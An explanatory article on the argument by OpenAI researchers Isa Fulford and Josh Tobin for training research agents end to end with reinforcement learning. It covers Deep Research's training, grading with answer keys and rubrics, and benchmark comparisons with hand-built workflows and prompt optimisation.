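# Isa Fulford's case for training AI agents end to end with reinforcement learning

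## What do Fulford and Tobin claim about how agents should be built?

Isa Fulford is a researcher at OpenAI who works on post-training, the stage in which developers give an already capable language model particular skills and habits. OpenAI released Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature, on February 2, 2025. A user types in a request and, five to thirty minutes later, gets a report that cites its web sources. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) names Fulford and Zhiqing (Edward) Sun as research leads and lists Josh Tobin under leadership. Tobin had worked at OpenAI in its early days, left to co-found a machine-learning start-up called Gantry, and came back in September 2024, some months after Fulford and a colleague, Yash Patil, had begun the project.

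In several interviews and talks in 2025, Fulford and Tobin argued that agents of this kind work best when developers train one model on whole tasks rather than writing out the steps for it. An agent here is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, such as a search engine, and reacting to what they return. The usual alternative is a hand-built workflow, a program that follows steps in an order set by people and calls a language model at some of them. In the simplest kind, a prompt chain, each call passes its output to the next.

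In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be an answer key, a program, another model or a person. End-to-end training applies this to the entire job, from request to finished report, and rewards the model for the result.

### One request, handled two ways

Suppose a company wants a survey of the European market for electric cargo bikes. A hand-built workflow might have a model write five search queries, download the top results, then have a model summarise each page and merge the summaries into a report. If the first two sources conflict, with one putting annual sales at €1 billion and the other at €2.5 billion, the program still moves on to the next step. The merging call receives the two summaries but can't look anything up, so the report ends up with one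 figure, both, or a vague range.

A developer who has seen this happen can add a step that compares figures and runs another search when they differ. But the right search depends on why they differ. The larger figure may include bikes without motors, it may be a forecast for 2030, or a press release may have misquoted the original study.

A trained agent has the same search tool but no fixed order of steps. After reading both figures, it can open the methodology page for the larger estimate, find that it counts unpowered bikes, look for a breakdown, subtract those bikes, and go on to the manufacturers. It can also miss the conflict between the figures. The case for training is that a model rewarded for correct results on thousands of such tasks will more often choose a useful next step.

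### The premises

The fullest version of the argument comes from an episode of the podcast Training Data, recorded about three weeks after the launch and published as Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*. It was a friendly setting. Fulford and Tobin were talking about their own product, and Fulford had once been a scout for Sequoia, a venture capital firm. Their reasoning separates into five premises:

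1. Fulford: nobody can foresee the steps of a research task. The model has to react to live web pages and change strategy because of what it finds, so no script could be "as flexible as what the model is able to learn through training".

2. Tobin: workflows make quick prototypes and then break. Tobin's start-up had tried building agents as a graph of operations, with language models at some of the nodes and a human-written logic over the whole. This approach "falls down pretty quickly in the real world", because developers cannot anticipate all the situations the model will meet.

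3. Tobin: the models inside a workflow are often poor decision makers, because nobody trained them to make those decisions. Their training covered tasks that only look similar.

4. Tobin: "you get what you optimize for". If developers can optimise directly for the outcome they want, the results will be much better than if they glue together models that nobody optimised for the whole task.

5. Tobin: people in the field keep believing that they can write something smarter than what a model would learn, and as the field progresses they keep turning out to be wrong.

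Fulford's point about unforeseeable steps is a reason to let a model choose the steps, but not yet a reason to train it for that purpose. A developer can also take an existing model, give it a search tool and tell it to keep going until it is done. According to Sequoia Capital's *How OpenAI Built its Groundbreaking Deep Research Product ft. Isa Fulford*, an AI-written summary of a talk, OpenAI's own team started this way, building its first demo by prompting existing models with no new training.

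The step from "let the model choose" to "train it" depends on Tobin's claim that ordinary models have never practised these decisions. That claim was plausible for the general-purpose models of 2023 and 2024, but it weakens as developers include more tool use in the training of every model they sell.

The cargo-bike survey illustrates the premise about optimisation. A developer can tune the summarising step to produce short, accurate summaries, but these may well leave out how each source defined the market. That omission doesn't count as an error at the summarising step, yet it leaves the later steps unable to resolve the conflict. Rewarding the final report trains every decision that led to it, including what to keep from each page. Tobin's premise is conditional, however. Developers must be able to optimise for the outcome itself, which for a long report requires a grader that can tell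 a good one from a bad one.

Tobin's historical premise closely resembles the argument of "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton reviewed the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He argued that general methods that improve with more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtake systems that rely on knowledge built in by researchers. He granted that built-in knowledge helps at first, which fits Tobin's remark about prototypes. In the May 2025 interview discussed below, Tobin credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a similar idea, that good models are better than people at designing these systems.

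The parallel is limited. Sutton was describing decades of research, and a company that needs a working product within months may sensibly take the short-run gain. Deep Research also still relied on human judgement. People chose the tasks, the tools and the grader, and Tobin called the team's high-quality data sets one of the hidden keys to its success.

It is harder to say how much of that success came from the training method. One of the hosts asked whether the "magic" lay in live web access or in the model's reasoning, and Fulford said it was a combination. Fulford said other search products were less flexible because their makers had not trained them end to end, but also that much of the analytical ability came from o3, the OpenAI reasoning model the team started with. Because that base model was unusually strong, the product's success is weak evidence for the importance of any one factor.

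### The stronger claim of March 2025

In February, Fulford had said that something like Deep Research was "probably a better approach" for flexible tasks. Fulford went further and stated a requirement in a talk with Sun at the OpenAI Forum, the company's community for outside experts. In the transcript that OpenAI (2025) posted in March, Fulford said that developers who want a robust agent really need to train it by end-to-end reinforcement learning, with practice tasks that follow "the real distribution" of the work it will do. This distribution is the range of tasks an agent meets and how often each occurs relative to the others.

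The statement is a little milder in context. Fulford was explaining why the team had not simply trained a model on mathematics and coding and hoped that the skill would carry over to everyday research. As advice to train models on tasks that resemble the real ones, it is hard to fault.

Taken literally, this claim is hard to reconcile with what happened after the launch. Fulford was most surprised by how many people used Deep Research for coding, which Fulford "hadn't considered" much as a use. Tobin was embarrassed that the team had not thought of it, and impressed by how well it worked. Coding was therefore a sizeable part of real use, and users found the agent valuable for it even though the team had not deliberately prepared the agent for that work. The base model may explain this, because OpenAI's reasoning models had already been trained on coding problems.

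### What error recovery is worth

On the TWIML AI podcast in May 2025, Tobin added that reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks helps models recover from failures more easily, according to the show notes, TWIML's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025). He also said that if a model gets each step right 90% of the time, its accuracy drops sharply over ten steps, according to *Evolution of AI Agents*, a summary of the interview by the software vendor ZenML.

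The arithmetic is simple. Let *p* be the chance that a step goes right, *r* the share of errors that the system repairs, and *n* the number of steps. If errors are independent and a single unrepaired one ruins the task, the chance of success is (*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*)ⁿ. For ten steps:

| Reliability of each step | No errors repaired | Half repaired | Four in five repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 82% |
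| 95% | 60% | 78% | 90% |

At 95% reliability, then, repairing half of the errors raises success from about 60% to about 78%. Some tasks take many more steps. Sun showed the Forum a Deep Research run on a slide that left out "maybe hundreds" of them. In a 100-step task at 95% reliability, success is below 1% with no repairs and only 8% with half of the errors repaired. The formula underestimates success in real research in one way, because a useless search usually wastes a minute and does not spoil the report. It can also overestimate success, because one wrong assumption early on may cause errors in everything after it.

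None of this yet favours training, because a workflow can also retry, and *r* doesn't depend on whether the repair comes from training or from a developer's code. Tobin's example, as ZenML relates it, is an agent that searches for the wrong term and gets irrelevant results. An untrained model may go off track or conclude that the user's question makes no sense, while a trained one tries a different term. But any developer would find this failure in an afternoon of testing, and a short loop that checks relevance and rewords the query fixes much of it. If a developer foresees four in five errors and writes repairs that work, the workflow reaches 90% in the table and beats an agent that repairs only half.

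So the argument depends on whether people can foresee the repairs a task will need. A workflow can repair only the errors that somebody planned for, while an agent can also repair others if it notices them and responds sensibly. This difference hardly matters for a mistyped search, but it matters a good deal for the conflicting cargo-bike figures, where the remedy depends on the cause. Fulford had this kind of task in mind from the start.

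### Where they would keep human-written steps

Sonya Huang, one of the podcast's hosts, asked whether the many companies that prompt OpenAI's models for specific jobs would do better to train models end to end. Fulford said that a graph of the kind Tobin had described makes a lot of sense for a very specific and fairly predictable process, but that training is better where a job has many edge cases or needs flexibility. Matching invoices to purchase orders would suit a graph. This answer follows from the premise about unforeseeable steps, which gives no reason to train a model when people can foresee the steps. Fulford did not say how many edge cases would justify training, so the answer leaves open what to do for the many jobs between these two kinds.

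Tobin made an exception for hard rules, saying that if the model must not touch a certain database, it is better to put that rule into human-written logic than into the model. Reinforcement learning only makes behaviour more or less likely, whereas a correctly set up access restriction blocks the forbidden action every time.

Deep Research, which Fulford and Tobin contrasted with hand-built workflows, was itself a very short workflow in which a step that people had fixed in advance came before a long agent run. ChatGPT first asked the user clarifying questions. Fulford and Sun told the Forum audience that these came from a different model, GPT-4o, which then handed the request to the trained agent. Fulford explained that people seldom put every detail into a first message and could otherwise wait half an hour for the wrong report.

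Tobin also advised companies not to consider training their own models until they have exhausted what the large model providers offer, ZenML reports. This is consistent with the case for end-to-end training if the providers do that training and other companies buy the result, an arrangement that would benefit OpenAI.

### Later statements

By July 2025 Fulford's team had merged with the one behind Operator, OpenAI's agent for clicking through websites, and together they had built ChatGPT agent. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*, Huang asked whether the shared training method was now OpenAI's standard technique for agents. Fulford thought it could go "really far" but added that "we probably need other things too", without saying which. This is more guarded than the March statement. Fulford leaned towards a future with one general agent rather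 than many specialised ones, and Sun reported that skills learned for one kind of task carried over to others.

Fulford's last extended public interviews appear to be from that summer. The latest, a16z's *GPT-5 and Agents Breakdown*, came out in August, when Fulford was leading the Deep Research and ChatGPT agent team within post-training. Fulford's November 2025 comment in Briefly's *OpenAI's new ChatGPT shopping tool promises 'in-depth' research* was only about which websites the new tool may read.

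OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes the shopping tool's model as a version of GPT-5 mini that the company trained by reinforcement learning specifically for shopping tasks. Months after Fulford and Sun had advocated a single general agent, OpenAI still trained a small model for a narrow range of tasks, much as Fulford had recommended in March.

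## How is an agent trained end to end, and what tasks and data does it need?

Fulford and Sun gave their fullest account of the training in the March 2025 talk at the OpenAI Forum. They started from a reasoning model, a language model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out its thinking before it answers. They gave it a simplified browser with a few fixed actions, such as sending a search query, clicking a link and scrolling. They also gave it a tool for running Python code in a sandbox, a closed environment where faulty code can do no harm. The team then put together tasks for the model to practise using both tools.

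In each attempt, the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. It might write a few lines about what it needs to know, send a query, read the results, revise its plan, run a calculation, and so on until it gives an answer. Researchers call the full record of an attempt a trajectory. The grader scores the answer and the algorithm updates the model, without anyone having to say which searches were good.

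### An example task

Sun showed the audience one of the training tasks, which was to find the title of a paper published between 2018 and 2023 at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. The paper's first two authors are from Google Research, the third is from New York University, and the last is from both Google Research and Brown University. The answer is *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* by Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), though it is garbled in the published transcript. The affiliations on the paper's first page match those in the task.

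Sun suggested that the model might write a program to collect all the EMNLP papers from those years, extract the authors' names, and look up where each author worked at the time. Papers usually print affiliations under the names, so reading them there would be shorter. The task doesn't require either method, and a grader that checks only the title rewards both.

A task like this is easy to write and grade but takes a lot of work to solve. Someone who has the paper can copy out the affiliations in a minute, and the grader only compares two titles. The agent starts from the affiliations and has to sift through thousands of papers.

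### One update, with numbers

OpenAI has not published its algorithm, as DeepLearning.AI noted in *Agents Go Deep*, its article on the launch. A common published method of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts each task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts with one another. The example here follows a simplified version that Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*.

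Suppose the model attempts the EMNLP task eight times and finds the right paper twice. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is 0.25. The algorithm gives each attempt *i* a weight, which is its reward minus the mean:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*₁, …, *R*₈)

The two right attempts get +0.75 each and the six wrong ones −0.25 each. The algorithm then changes the model's parameters in proportion to

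Σᵢ *A*ᵢ ∇ log *p*(τᵢ)

Here *p*(τᵢ) is the probability of everything the model wrote in attempt *i*, given what the tools returned, and ∇ log *p*(τᵢ) is the direction in which changing the model's weights raises this probability fastest. The update therefore makes all the reasoning and tool calls in the right attempts somewhat more likely, and those in the wrong attempts somewhat less likely. Practical versions also limit how much a single update can change the model.

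The weight applies to the whole attempt, including its mistakes. If a successful attempt contains three pointless searches, this update makes them more likely too. But over thousands of tasks, useful steps turn up more often in successful attempts than in failed ones, and pointless searches don't. A reward for the final answer can therefore train the decisions made along the way, though it takes a great many attempts.

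Details of the formula can matter for long tasks. The original GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the rewards and by the length of the attempt, and Liu and colleagues object to both. Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to tasks that the model almost always or almost never solves. Dividing by length gives a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong attempt of 1,000 tokens gets, so the model can drift towards longer wrong attempts. Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes an open research agent trained with the plain difference from the mean, as in the example.

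If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every weight is zero, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task 25% of the time has about a 90% chance of getting at least one success and one failure in eight attempts. That chance falls to 57% at a success rate of 10%, and to 8% at 1%. Developers can keep sampling until they have both outcomes, but according to *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) this takes about ten attempts on average at a success rate of 10%. By the same reasoning it takes about a hundred at 1%, which requires a lot of computation when each attempt involves many minutes of browsing.

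Alibaba's team therefore tests its tasks on the model before reinforcement learning begins and removes those the model always or never solves. During training, the team drops tasks the model has mastered and adds others that are no longer too hard for it.

### Making tasks that are hard but solvable

Tobin told Sequoia Capital's podcast that data quality is probably the biggest factor in the quality of the resulting model, though he said he was speaking as an observer who had not been there from the start. Alibaba's researchers similarly concluded from their own experiments that success depended more on good data and a stable training environment than on the choice of algorithm.

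What good data means in practice is easier to see in open projects. Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, describe how they build search questions with several language models:

1. One model looks for an obscure but well-documented item, such as an entry in an archive.
2. Another writes clues to it. Each main clue fits many candidates, but together they fit only one. The model then replaces some of the names in the clues with further clues, so that a solver has to work those out as well.
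3. A checking model searches for a different item that also fits the question. If it finds one, the question goes back for repair.
4. A strong model tries to solve the question from scratch and has to reach the expected answer with supporting sources.
5. A solver with web access attempts the finished question. If it succeeds in only a few tool calls, there is probably a shortcut, and the clues that are too easy to search for need to be vaguer. If it fails, the question goes to a further review, because it may be hard or it may simply be broken.

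Searching for a second answer would matter for the EMNLP task too. If another paper had the same pattern of affiliations, an agent could find it, answer correctly and still score zero. If many questions had this flaw, the model would learn to avoid good research.

A solver has to try the tasks because people are poor judges of what will be hard for a model. OpenAI had experts rate Deep Research on tasks from their own fields, and Fulford told the OpenAI Forum that the success rate was related more closely to a task's estimated economic value than to the hours a person would need. Fulford concluded that what is hard for models differs from what is time-consuming for people.

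The choice of training tasks depends on their intended use as well as their difficulty. In the July 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Fulford said the ChatGPT agent team starts with the uses it wants to support and works backwards through the training to the product. Identifying an obscure paper from its authors' employers trains an agent to search persistently, but few people need that done. Someone who wants a market survey also needs the agent to notice conflicting figures and explain them clearly.

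Open projects have had trouble with this second kind of skill. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) criticises earlier end-to-end projects for concentrating on search and lacking a systematic way to teach long chains of reasoning, cross-checking of sources and report writing. Its developers had a reason to stress the gap, since they were presenting a rival system. But the criticism is plausible, because questions with short answers are much easier to grade.

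### Grading a long report

Sun told Sequoia Capital that as long as developers can judge whether a result is good, they can "kind of reliably" train the model to do better at the task. Developers usually judge a report of several thousand words with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the training tasks ranged from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with rubrics, and a reasoning model graded the responses against those answers or rubrics. Fulford said the team also tried to make sure during training that citations were correct.

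For the cargo-bike survey, a rubric might give four points for explaining why the two sales estimates differ, three for a sourced figure that covers only electric bikes, two for naming the main manufacturers and one for a clear structure. Suppose four attempts score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3 out of 1. The mean is 0.6, so their weights are +0.3, 0, 0 and −0.3, and the update works as before. Partial credit also lets the model learn from a task even if none of its reports is fully satisfactory.

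The hard part is writing the rubric. The one for cargo bikes has to reflect the conflict between published figures, which a language model may miss if it writes the criteria from memory. Developers can have the model search the web first and base the criteria on what it finds. They can also revise the criteria during training, as the agent's reports improve and start to show different weaknesses. These steps make a rubric more informative, but the score still depends on a model's reading of the report, whereas scoring the EMNLP task only requires comparing titles.

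### How much data, and from whom?

Fulford told Sequoia Capital that reinforcement learning is "very data efficient" and that a small, carefully chosen set of tasks can teach a model new capabilities. The comparison was with pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pre-training uses so much text that almost any set of tasks is small next to it.

The claim is about the number of tasks, not the computing needed to learn from them. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports one setting for an open model for mathematics and search in which each training step uses 384 problems with eight attempts at each, or up to 3,072 trajectories. Each trajectory can run to about 65,000 newly generated tokens, so a single step may involve about 200 million. The summary of *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, Sequoia Capital's interview with two people from the start-up Prime Intellect, describes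 this as trading computing power for expertise. A company with little expert data can get more out of that data by letting a model practise on it many times.

A small data set isn't necessarily cheap either. The *Thomson Technical Report*, from the information company Thomson Reuters, puts the final training run of the company's larger model at under $450,000 and the whole development at about $40 million. The total includes staff, computing, outside vendors and payments to subject experts, and much of it went into research and infrastructure the company can reuse. The cost of the data isn't listed separately, but the final run accounted for only about 1% of the total.

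The episode notes for No Priors' *Inside Deep Research with Isa Fulford* (April 2025) list a chapter on why human expert data matters. Fulford's Forum talk a month earlier suggests one reason. When the team read the agent's work on medical questions, Fulford said, they didn't necessarily know whether it was accurate. People who can't judge an answer can't write a good rubric for it. The Decoder's *AI training shifts from clickworkers to experts in physics biology and engineering* describes data suppliers such as Scale AI and Turing moving from cheap general labour to specialists who write tasks in their own fields.

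Alibaba's team, by contrast, generated its training data without human annotators. Its models assembled networks of linked facts from the web, wrote questions from them and then made the details vaguer. This suggests that experts are not essential when a question has a short answer that a program can check, though they are harder to replace when the grader has to recognise a sound medical or legal report.

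### Why a strong base model comes first

Sun's remark about gradable tasks leaves out the condition that the model must already succeed some of the time. As Liu and colleagues point out, a model that never reaches a right answer gets no reward to learn from, so reinforcement learning can't improve it.

OpenAI had tried to train web agents long before Deep Research. Its 2017 project, World of Bits, used reinforcement learning to teach agents to complete tasks on websites with a keyboard and mouse. To see why this was so difficult, suppose a booking takes ten correct clicks in a row and the page offers 20 things to click each time. An agent that clicks at random will succeed about once in ten trillion attempts. A model that understands the page well enough to choose correctly 80% of the time will succeed in about 11% of attempts, so eight attempts have a 60% chance of including both a success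 and a failure.

Casey Chu, who worked on Operator and then on ChatGPT agent, told Sequoia Capital that a model must be able to do basic tasks before reinforcement learning begins. Chu's team had spent two or perhaps three years getting a model to understand web pages well enough for that. Chu said the change since World of Bits was scale, and guessed that computing and training data had grown about 100,000-fold.

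Tobin made the same point with an analogy from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which learning from raw data is the cake, learning from labelled examples is the frosting, and reinforcement learning is the cherries on top. Tobin told Sequoia Capital that around 2015 and 2016, researchers were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. Now that language models are so capable, he said, developers can tune them for any use they can define a reward for.

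The open projects also do a good deal of training before reinforcement learning. In the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report*, Alibaba's researchers start from a pre-trained model and continue its training on artificial examples of how agents plan, reason and make decisions. They then train it to imitate successful trajectories from other models, and finally use reinforcement learning. They argue that a model trained only by imitation mimics without exploring, but they still use imitation to give it a reliable start. They call the whole sequence end-to-end training, although they reward the model for its final result only in the last stage.

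This makes it harder to say what reinforcement learning itself contributes. Fulford told the OpenAI Forum that behaviours such as correcting errors and trying several strategies emerge during training. But when Liu and colleagues gave mathematics problems to models that had not been through reinforcement learning, nearly all already produced remarks such as "wait" and went back over their work. One well-known model did this more often after reinforcement learning, but the extra self-checking did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. Some behaviours that seem to emerge during training may therefore have been present already and only become more frequent, though the tests didn't involve browsing, where the pattern may be different.

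### The same recipe with more tools

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, tested how far the method could extend. Its model could use a fast text browser, a visual browser with a mouse and keyboard, a terminal for running code, and an image generator. These tools shared one virtual machine, a simulated computer, so the model could download a file with one tool and edit it with another. Sun told Sequoia Capital that the team used the same technique as for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and rewarded the agent for completing hard tasks correctly and efficiently.

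The developers did not tell the model when to use each tool. According to Chu, it works this out by experimenting. To find a restaurant, for example, it could read reviews in the text browser, then switch to the visual browser to look at photographs of the food and check for a free table.

Sun said keeping training stable was one of the biggest challenges. Chu described thousands of virtual machines visiting the internet at once, and Sun described hundreds of thousands. Websites went down or hit their capacity limits. Such failures also distort the reward, because the model may get a zero for a series of sensible decisions if a search engine stops responding halfway through an attempt. Alibaba's team handled this by storing results, retrying failed calls and switching to backup services. It also tested its methods on an offline copy of Wikipedia before moving to the live web.

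Sun reported transfer between research, computer use and making slides, but he gave no measurements in the interview. A direct test would be to train a second version without, for example, the slide tasks and see whether it got worse at research.

Some apparent transfer may also come from shared training data. Fulford said in a talk summarised by Sequoia Capital that the general-purpose o3 is good at searching because OpenAI trained it with the tools and browsing data sets from Deep Research. Some narrow skills also remained weak. Chu said the new agent was much more accurate than Operator at clicking and filling in forms but still had trouble picking a date from a calendar menu, which Fulford called the hardest task of all.

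## Do trained agents beat hand-built workflows?

When OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025, it published scores on two public benchmarks and results from an internal test. The scores are now dated, but they were the company's main evidence that the training had worked.

### The launch results

Humanity's Last Exam has over 3,000 expert-level questions from more than 100 subjects. Deep Research got 26.6% of them right, against 9.1% for the earlier o1. But agent training was only one of three differences between the systems, since Deep Research also started from a newer base model and could browse the web and run Python. In the launch table, o3-mini, a small relative of o3, scored 13.0% without tools on the questions that had no images, which suggests that some of the gain came from the newer generation of models. To isolate the effect of the agent training, one would need a score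 for o3 itself with the same tools and no further training, which the table doesn't include.

GAIA tests assistants on questions that take several steps of browsing, reading files and calculating. Deep Research scored 67.36% on single attempts, against 63.64% for the previous leader. On the middle level of difficulty, the scores were 69.06% and 67.44%. H2O.ai, a competing software company, pointed out in *h2o ai tops the general ai assistant test* that OpenAI used GAIA's public set of 165 questions. The overall lead is therefore about six questions, and the lead on the middle level is one or two. The answers had also leaked widely online, so OpenAI blocked several websites to keep the model from finding them.

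The previous leader, which OpenAI's table does not name, was probably H2O.ai's agent, h2oGPTe. McKinney (2024), in *H2O.ai Tops GAIA Leaderboard*, gave its score as 65%, slightly different from the figure in OpenAI's table, perhaps because GAIA has a second set of questions with private answers. H2O.ai called the system an agent, so the model probably chose at least some of its own steps, and it may not count as a workflow in the strict sense. But H2O.ai built it by writing software around a model it had not trained, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In *H2O.ai sets the world record in GAIA Agentic AI benchmark with h2oGPTe*, the company reported a 15% gain over researchers from Google DeepMind who had used the same model. Better software around one model apparently raised the score by more than Deep Research's whole lead over h2oGPTe, even though Deep Research had both the agent training and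 a newer base model.

In the internal expert evaluation mentioned above, an answer passed if an expert in the field found it satisfactory, Fulford told the OpenAI Forum. The pass rate rose as the model was allowed more tool calls, which suggests that Deep Research made good use of extra time. OpenAI gave no pass rates for a workflow or an untrained model on the same tasks, so the test can't show whether they would have gained as much from more tool calls.

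All of this is well out of date. A June 2026 entry on GAIA's leaderboard scored 93.36% on the private questions, slightly above the roughly 92% that McKinney gives for humans.

### What a fair test holds fixed

A fair test would give the trained agent and the hand-built workflow the same tools and the same base model, since a better model can make up for a worse method. The test tasks would be new to both, because an agent that has practised on very similar tasks may have learned the quirks of the benchmark.

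A fair comparison also requires equal computing budgets. Sun told the Forum audience that OpenAI's earlier SearchGPT was a workflow that gathered information in one pass, and that Deep Research could handle much longer tasks. But SearchGPT had to answer almost instantly, while Deep Research could take half an hour. A workflow given half an hour could also run more searches and check its sources.

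Many studies compare a trained agent with the same model without that training, run in a ReAct loop that alternates reasoning and tool calls. This is a good way to measure what training adds. But the untrained model in a ReAct loop already chooses its own steps, so an agent that beats it may still lose to the best workflow a skilled developer could write.

### Everyday tasks in simulated apps

Some of the cleanest comparisons use AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with about 100 invented users. The agent writes Python code, runs it and reads the result, often over dozens of turns. A program then checks whether the apps are in the right state.

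In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion parameters directly in AppWorld. The model completed 39.2% of the tasks before reinforcement learning and 71.3% after. OpenAI's o1, without such training, completed 61.9%.

*Explore More, Drift Less* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a smaller open model, Qwen3-14B. It also lists results that other teams got with the same base model. One of their systems, ReMe, leaves the model unchanged and gives it a memory of procedures drawn from earlier attempts. Another, ESAT, trains the model to imitate another model's trajectories on artificial tasks. Pu and colleagues used only reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if the agent passed every check and 0 otherwise.

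| System on Qwen3-14B | Method | Standard tasks | Harder tasks, some with new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | No additions | 32.4% | 19.7% |
| ReMe | Added memory | 42.0% | not reported |
| ESAT | Training by imitation | 75.2% | 58.5% |
| Pu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 83.2% | 66.1% |

The teams ran their own tests under different conditions, so small differences mean little, but these are large. On the standard tasks, the memory added about 10 points, while each kind of training added more than 40. This supports Tobin's premise that untrained models make poor decisions inside an agent. It supports rewarding the outcome less clearly, because imitation achieved most of the gain without such rewards. However, imitation needs a capable model to copy, which a developer at the frontier may not have.

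Higher limits at run time do not explain the gain. When Pu and colleagues doubled the number of turns and nearly doubled the amount of text the model could work with, the untrained model rose from 22.8% to 32.4%, still far below the 79.5% the trained model reached under the lower limits. But this shows that an untrained model can also benefit from more steps, which is a reason not to read too much into OpenAI's chart of pass rates and tool calls.

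Preparation took a lot of computing, though. The team ran 32 attempts at each of 90 practice tasks in each of 90 rounds, or about 259,000 attempts in all. A developer writing a workflow could study the same 90 tasks by hand with much less computing.

The method also worked in software repair. Pu and colleagues kept the surrounding program and the budget the same, and a 9-billion-parameter model fixed 31.3% of the problems before training and 47.9% after. They removed every code repository in the test from the training data, so the agent could not have trained on the same projects.

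Even very large models do badly in other simulated environments without training there. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Group-Graph Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a prompted model with 397 billion parameters succeeded on only 17.2% of tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. After reinforcement learning, models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters did much better than the prompted ones. Agents can learn an environment's conventions by training in it, so some of the gain may come from knowledge that a developer could have put into the instructions.

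### Research on the web

Web research is closer to what Fulford and Tobin had in mind, and there the advantage of training looks smaller. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, trained several open models to search and visit web pages. Their results include six systems that use the same reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on part of GAIA:

| System on QwQ-32B | Training for web research | Score |
|---|---|---|
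| Plain ReAct loop | None | 37.8% |
| Search-o1 | None | 39.8% |
| WebThinker, basic version | None | 44.7% |
| WebThinker, trained version | Reinforcement learning | 48.5% |
| SimpleDeepSearcher | Imitation | 50.5% |
| WebDancer | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 51.5% |

The percentages imply a test of 103 questions, so each question is worth about one point. The best software built around the untrained model solved seven more questions than the plain loop, and WebDancer solved seven more than that. With so few questions, a gap of seven could easily be due to chance. All three trained systems beat all three untrained ones, but the margin over the best untrained one is modest.

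Wu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning after imitation substantially improved models that had not been through reasoning training. It improved QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, only marginally, although the model's answers became more consistent from one attempt to the next. The researchers suggest that very long trajectories gave QwQ-32B too little reward to learn from.

When Wu and colleagues skipped imitation and used only reinforcement learning, QwQ-32B solved 5% of the questions, even with three attempts at each. The untrained model did far better in a plain loop, so something in this run probably went badly wrong. Wu and colleagues conclude that an agent first needs imitation to learn to follow instructions over many steps with several tools. But Pu and colleagues got their AppWorld results without an imitation stage, so this can't be true of every model and task.

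In *DeepResearcher*, Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) also trained a model without imitation. The model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 80,000 questions, using live web search. They compared it with their own version of Search-o1, a prompted agent that could also search the web. The largest gain they report, 28.9 points, was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a question set that also supplied more than a third of the training data. On three question sets not used in training, the gains were 9.3, 9.6 and 19.2 points.

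Their results also include a very simple workflow that fetches passages from a local collection and has the model answer from them. On PopQA, a set of questions about single facts, the workflow scored 48.8%, compared with 43.4% for the prompted web agent and 52.7% for the trained one. On MuSiQue, where each question requires several linked facts, it scored 10.0%, compared with 19.7% for the prompted agent and 29.3% for the trained one. This roughly fits Fulford's exception for predictable processes, because flexibility adds little when one lookup is nearly always enough.

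Training can also make an agent worse. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions of Search-R1, which other researchers had trained to search a local copy of Wikipedia. One version beat the prompted agent on all seven question sets when both used local search. The other scored 49.2% on TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, compared with 61.1% for the prompted agent. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) points out that teams use such varied set-ups that it is hard to tell which factors improve performance.

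### Optimising the prompts

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the case for reinforcement learning. The GEPA method improves the written instructions in a workflow without changing the model. It runs the workflow on a few tasks. A language model then reads what happened at each step, the score and any comments from the grader, such as an error message, and rewrites the prompt for one step. If the score on those tasks improves, GEPA adds the new version to a pool. It continues from versions that did best on at least one task, so that it does not keep refining a single early success.

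One of the workflows answers questions that require two rounds of searching. The original prompt for the second search was just an instruction to write a query, given the question and a summary of the first search's results. GEPA turned it into about a page of advice. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region. Tobin expected models to learn this kind of correction through training, but here it is written in plain English that a developer can read and edit.

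Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm introduced above, on six tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B. The average score rose from 45.2% to 48.9% with reinforcement learning and to 54.9% with GEPA. The largest gap was on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. GEPA scored 62.3% there and reinforcement learning 43.3%. Reinforcement learning did better on AIME, a mathematics competition, with 38% against 32%. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 attempts per task, while GEPA used about 1,800 to 7,100.

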